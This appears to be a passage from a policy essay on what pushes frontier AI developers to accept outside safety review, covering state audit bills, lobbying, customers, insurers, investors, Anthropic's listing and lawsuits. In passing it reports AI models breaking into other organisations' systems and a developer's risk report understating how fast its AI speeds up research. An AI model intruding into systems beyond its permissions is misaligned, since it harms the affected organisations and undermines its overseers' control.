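Amodei's promise is stronger than the February policy because it doesn't depend on competitors. But Anthropic still decides when it is confident enough. A reviewer could hold the company to the promise more easily if Anthropic wrote it into the policy and said what evidence would be sufficient.

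### Lobbying on compulsory audits

Developers who complain of competitive pressure have a mixed record of supporting shared rules, even though such rules would remove much of that pressure.

In July 2026, the Massachusetts Senate passed a bill that would require independent reviewers to assess the catastrophic risks of leading developers' models at least every 120 days. The reviewers would publish their findings, but the state couldn't use them to halt development. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reports that OpenAI objected to the plan and preferred that states follow the Illinois law, which requires only an annual compliance audit.

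Donnie Fowler, who leads OpenAI's state policy work, compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts reviews to taking the engine apart and putting it back together. He said inconsistent state rules would only cause confusion. OpenAI also warned that the Massachusetts reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect against the risks lawmakers fear.

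The complaint about inconsistency is reasonable, since a developer might have to prepare similar evidence for several states on different dates. The complaint about delay is weaker, because the bill wouldn't require a developer to wait for a review before releasing a model. Reviews would take up staff time, and an unfavorable one might persuade the developer to wait, but that delay would be a benefit if the reviewer was right.

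The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Google also opposed Anthropic's position on the bill. Anthropic called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country." The company may have less to lose than its rivals, because it already publishes regular risk reports and has the most experience with outside review of them. Its own draft federal bill would make it hard for the government to block a model.

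In September, OpenAI backed the independent audit requirement in the federal FRONTIER Act, though CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that the company hasn't endorsed the whole bill. The Act's verifiers would judge safeguards directly, a kind of review OpenAI had opposed in Boston.

New York Assemblymember Alex Bores, who sponsored the state's RAISE Act, accuses technology companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cites OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory audits in several states, including Massachusetts.

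A more charitable explanation is that a national rule would apply to every American developer at once and cost less to follow than differing state rules. But Congress may take years to pass the FRONTIER Act, or never pass it, and the version introduced in July would have stopped states from adding their own audit requirements. A company that opposes a state audit while supporting a federal one can end up with neither for a long time. OpenAI could answer Bores's charge by supporting state audit requirements that would end when an equivalent federal requirement began.

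### What customers can demand

Customers could put more financial pressure on a developer than any of the fines in the table. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about 21 percent of its third-quarter revenue, or roughly $3.6 billion. If one of them refused to install a new model until an outsider had reviewed it, Anthropic would have a strong reason to arrange the review.

Lawyers have begun advising businesses to check their contracts with AI developers for safety and reporting obligations, as Tam does in *United States*, an article on the new safety laws. But no large customer is publicly known to have delayed a purchase until an outside evaluator approved a model.

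In the best-documented case of pressure from a customer, the customer wanted fewer limits. In February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon also designated the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic is fighting the designation in court and has warned investors that other customers may delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. The dispute was about how customers may use a model, not about outside review, but it shows that a developer can lose business by insisting on limits.

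### Why insurers are not yet much help

An insurer could require a developer to pass an outside review before covering it, or offer lower premiums to developers that pass one. Andrew Freedman, whose non-profit helped draft the FRONTIER Act, and Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, expect compulsory verification to help an insurance market for AI developers develop. In *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026), they argue that insurers currently have no trusted, independent basis for judging catastrophic AI risk. If so, some good outside review must exist before insurance can bring about more.

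The size of the possible losses is another obstacle. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may be able to cover a catastrophic incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

An insurer that covers only a small part of the damage gives the developer only a small incentive to prevent it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an insurer covers the first $1 billion of a possible $100 billion loss, and the chance of the accident is one in a thousand each year. A fair premium, before the insurer's own costs, would be $1 million a year. If an outside review led to changes that halved the risk, the developer would save $500,000 a year in premiums, which is about what Anthropic earns in four minutes at its third-quarter pace.

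Insurance is more promising for smaller and more frequent accidents, such as an AI agent breaking into another company's systems. Insurers can learn from past claims how often these accidents happen, and they could require a review of a developer's test environments. It is not yet clear whether they will.

### Investors and the stock market

Anthropic's listing gave investors a chance to react to an outside review. On 5 November, METR published its finding that Anthropic's public risk report had understated how much its research was speeding up. Two weeks later, investors placed orders for nearly seven times as many shares as were available, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*. Anthropic had set its price range after METR's report appeared, and it priced the shares above that range.

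Demand might have been even higher without METR's criticism. But a finding that a company's AI is dangerously good at building its successor is also a sign of commercial success, because faster research means better products sooner. Some investors may therefore have welcomed METR's finding.

If investors began to care about outside reviews, they could have a lot of influence. At the offer price, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, including employees' options and restricted shares, so a 1 percent fall in the share price would reduce its value by $15 billion, ten times the largest fine in the table. Other shareholders couldn't easily force a change, however, because the seven co-founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes. This protects Anthropic both from investors who want it to move faster and from any who want it to be more careful.

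Securities law has had a clearer effect on what Anthropic discloses. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, so a company preparing to list has a strong reason to reveal its problems. In its prospectus, Anthropic described a month-long training delay and how its models had broken into other organisations' systems. It also warned that its models might improve faster than it could develop safeguards, according to CNA's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026).

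These disclosures give outside reviewers useful evidence, and a company that exaggerated its safety in a risk report could now face a shareholder lawsuit as well as criticism from METR. But a company can also reduce its legal risk by disclosing a danger without doing anything to remove it. If Anthropic has told investors that its safeguards may fall behind, those investors will find it harder to claim later that it misled them. There is no public evidence that securities liability has changed a decision about training or release.

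### The cost of incidents

Incidents have changed decisions, as in the pauses of 2026. After a break-in, the developer has to investigate, repair its systems and explain itself to the public.

Lawsuits add to the cost, although most of the recent ones are unresolved. Besides California's case over the Hugging Face break-in, eight states sued OpenAI in October for allegedly harming children and deceiving adults, according to Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) mentions a suit by a coalition of advocacy groups alleging that Anthropic and other developers knowingly built models capable of causing catastrophic harm. The Federal Trade Commission has sent Anthropic a formal demand for information. Anthropic told investors that the resulting scrutiny could force it to change how it tests or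 releases models, but it hasn't announced any such change.

Outside review could become more valuable to developers if courts treated it as evidence of reasonable care. After an accident, a developer could then defend itself by showing that it had followed a competent reviewer's advice, but a written warning it had ignored would count against it. That risk could tempt a developer to avoid reviews unless the law required them.

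### Would compulsory review protect the largest companies?

The Next Web notes that every time large AI companies publish a letter about safety, critics accuse them of wanting safety rules to protect themselves from competitors, but nobody has proved this motive.

Whatever the motive, thorough reviews burden small companies more than large ones, because some of the costs, such as preparing documents and giving outsiders secure access, don't depend on a company's size. If these costs came to $20 million a year, they would be about 0.03 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter pace, but 20 percent of the revenue of a start-up that sold $100 million a year. The start-up might also have to wait for a review, because five large developers with frequent reviews could keep most of the qualified evaluators busy.

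The dispute in Massachusetts is some evidence against the theory. Google and OpenAI are among the companies best able to afford frequent reviews, so they would presumably have welcomed the bill if they had expected it to shut out competitors. They may have judged that the reviews would slow them down more than they would slow a rival, or that a different rule would suit them better.

Basing fees on how much each developer spends on computing power would reduce this burden, and lawmakers could reserve some of the evaluators' time for newcomers. A start-up training one model would need far fewer reviews than a company running thousands of agents on its own systems. If the rules based the number of reviews on how many powerful models a company trains and how widely it uses them, the largest developers would face the most work.
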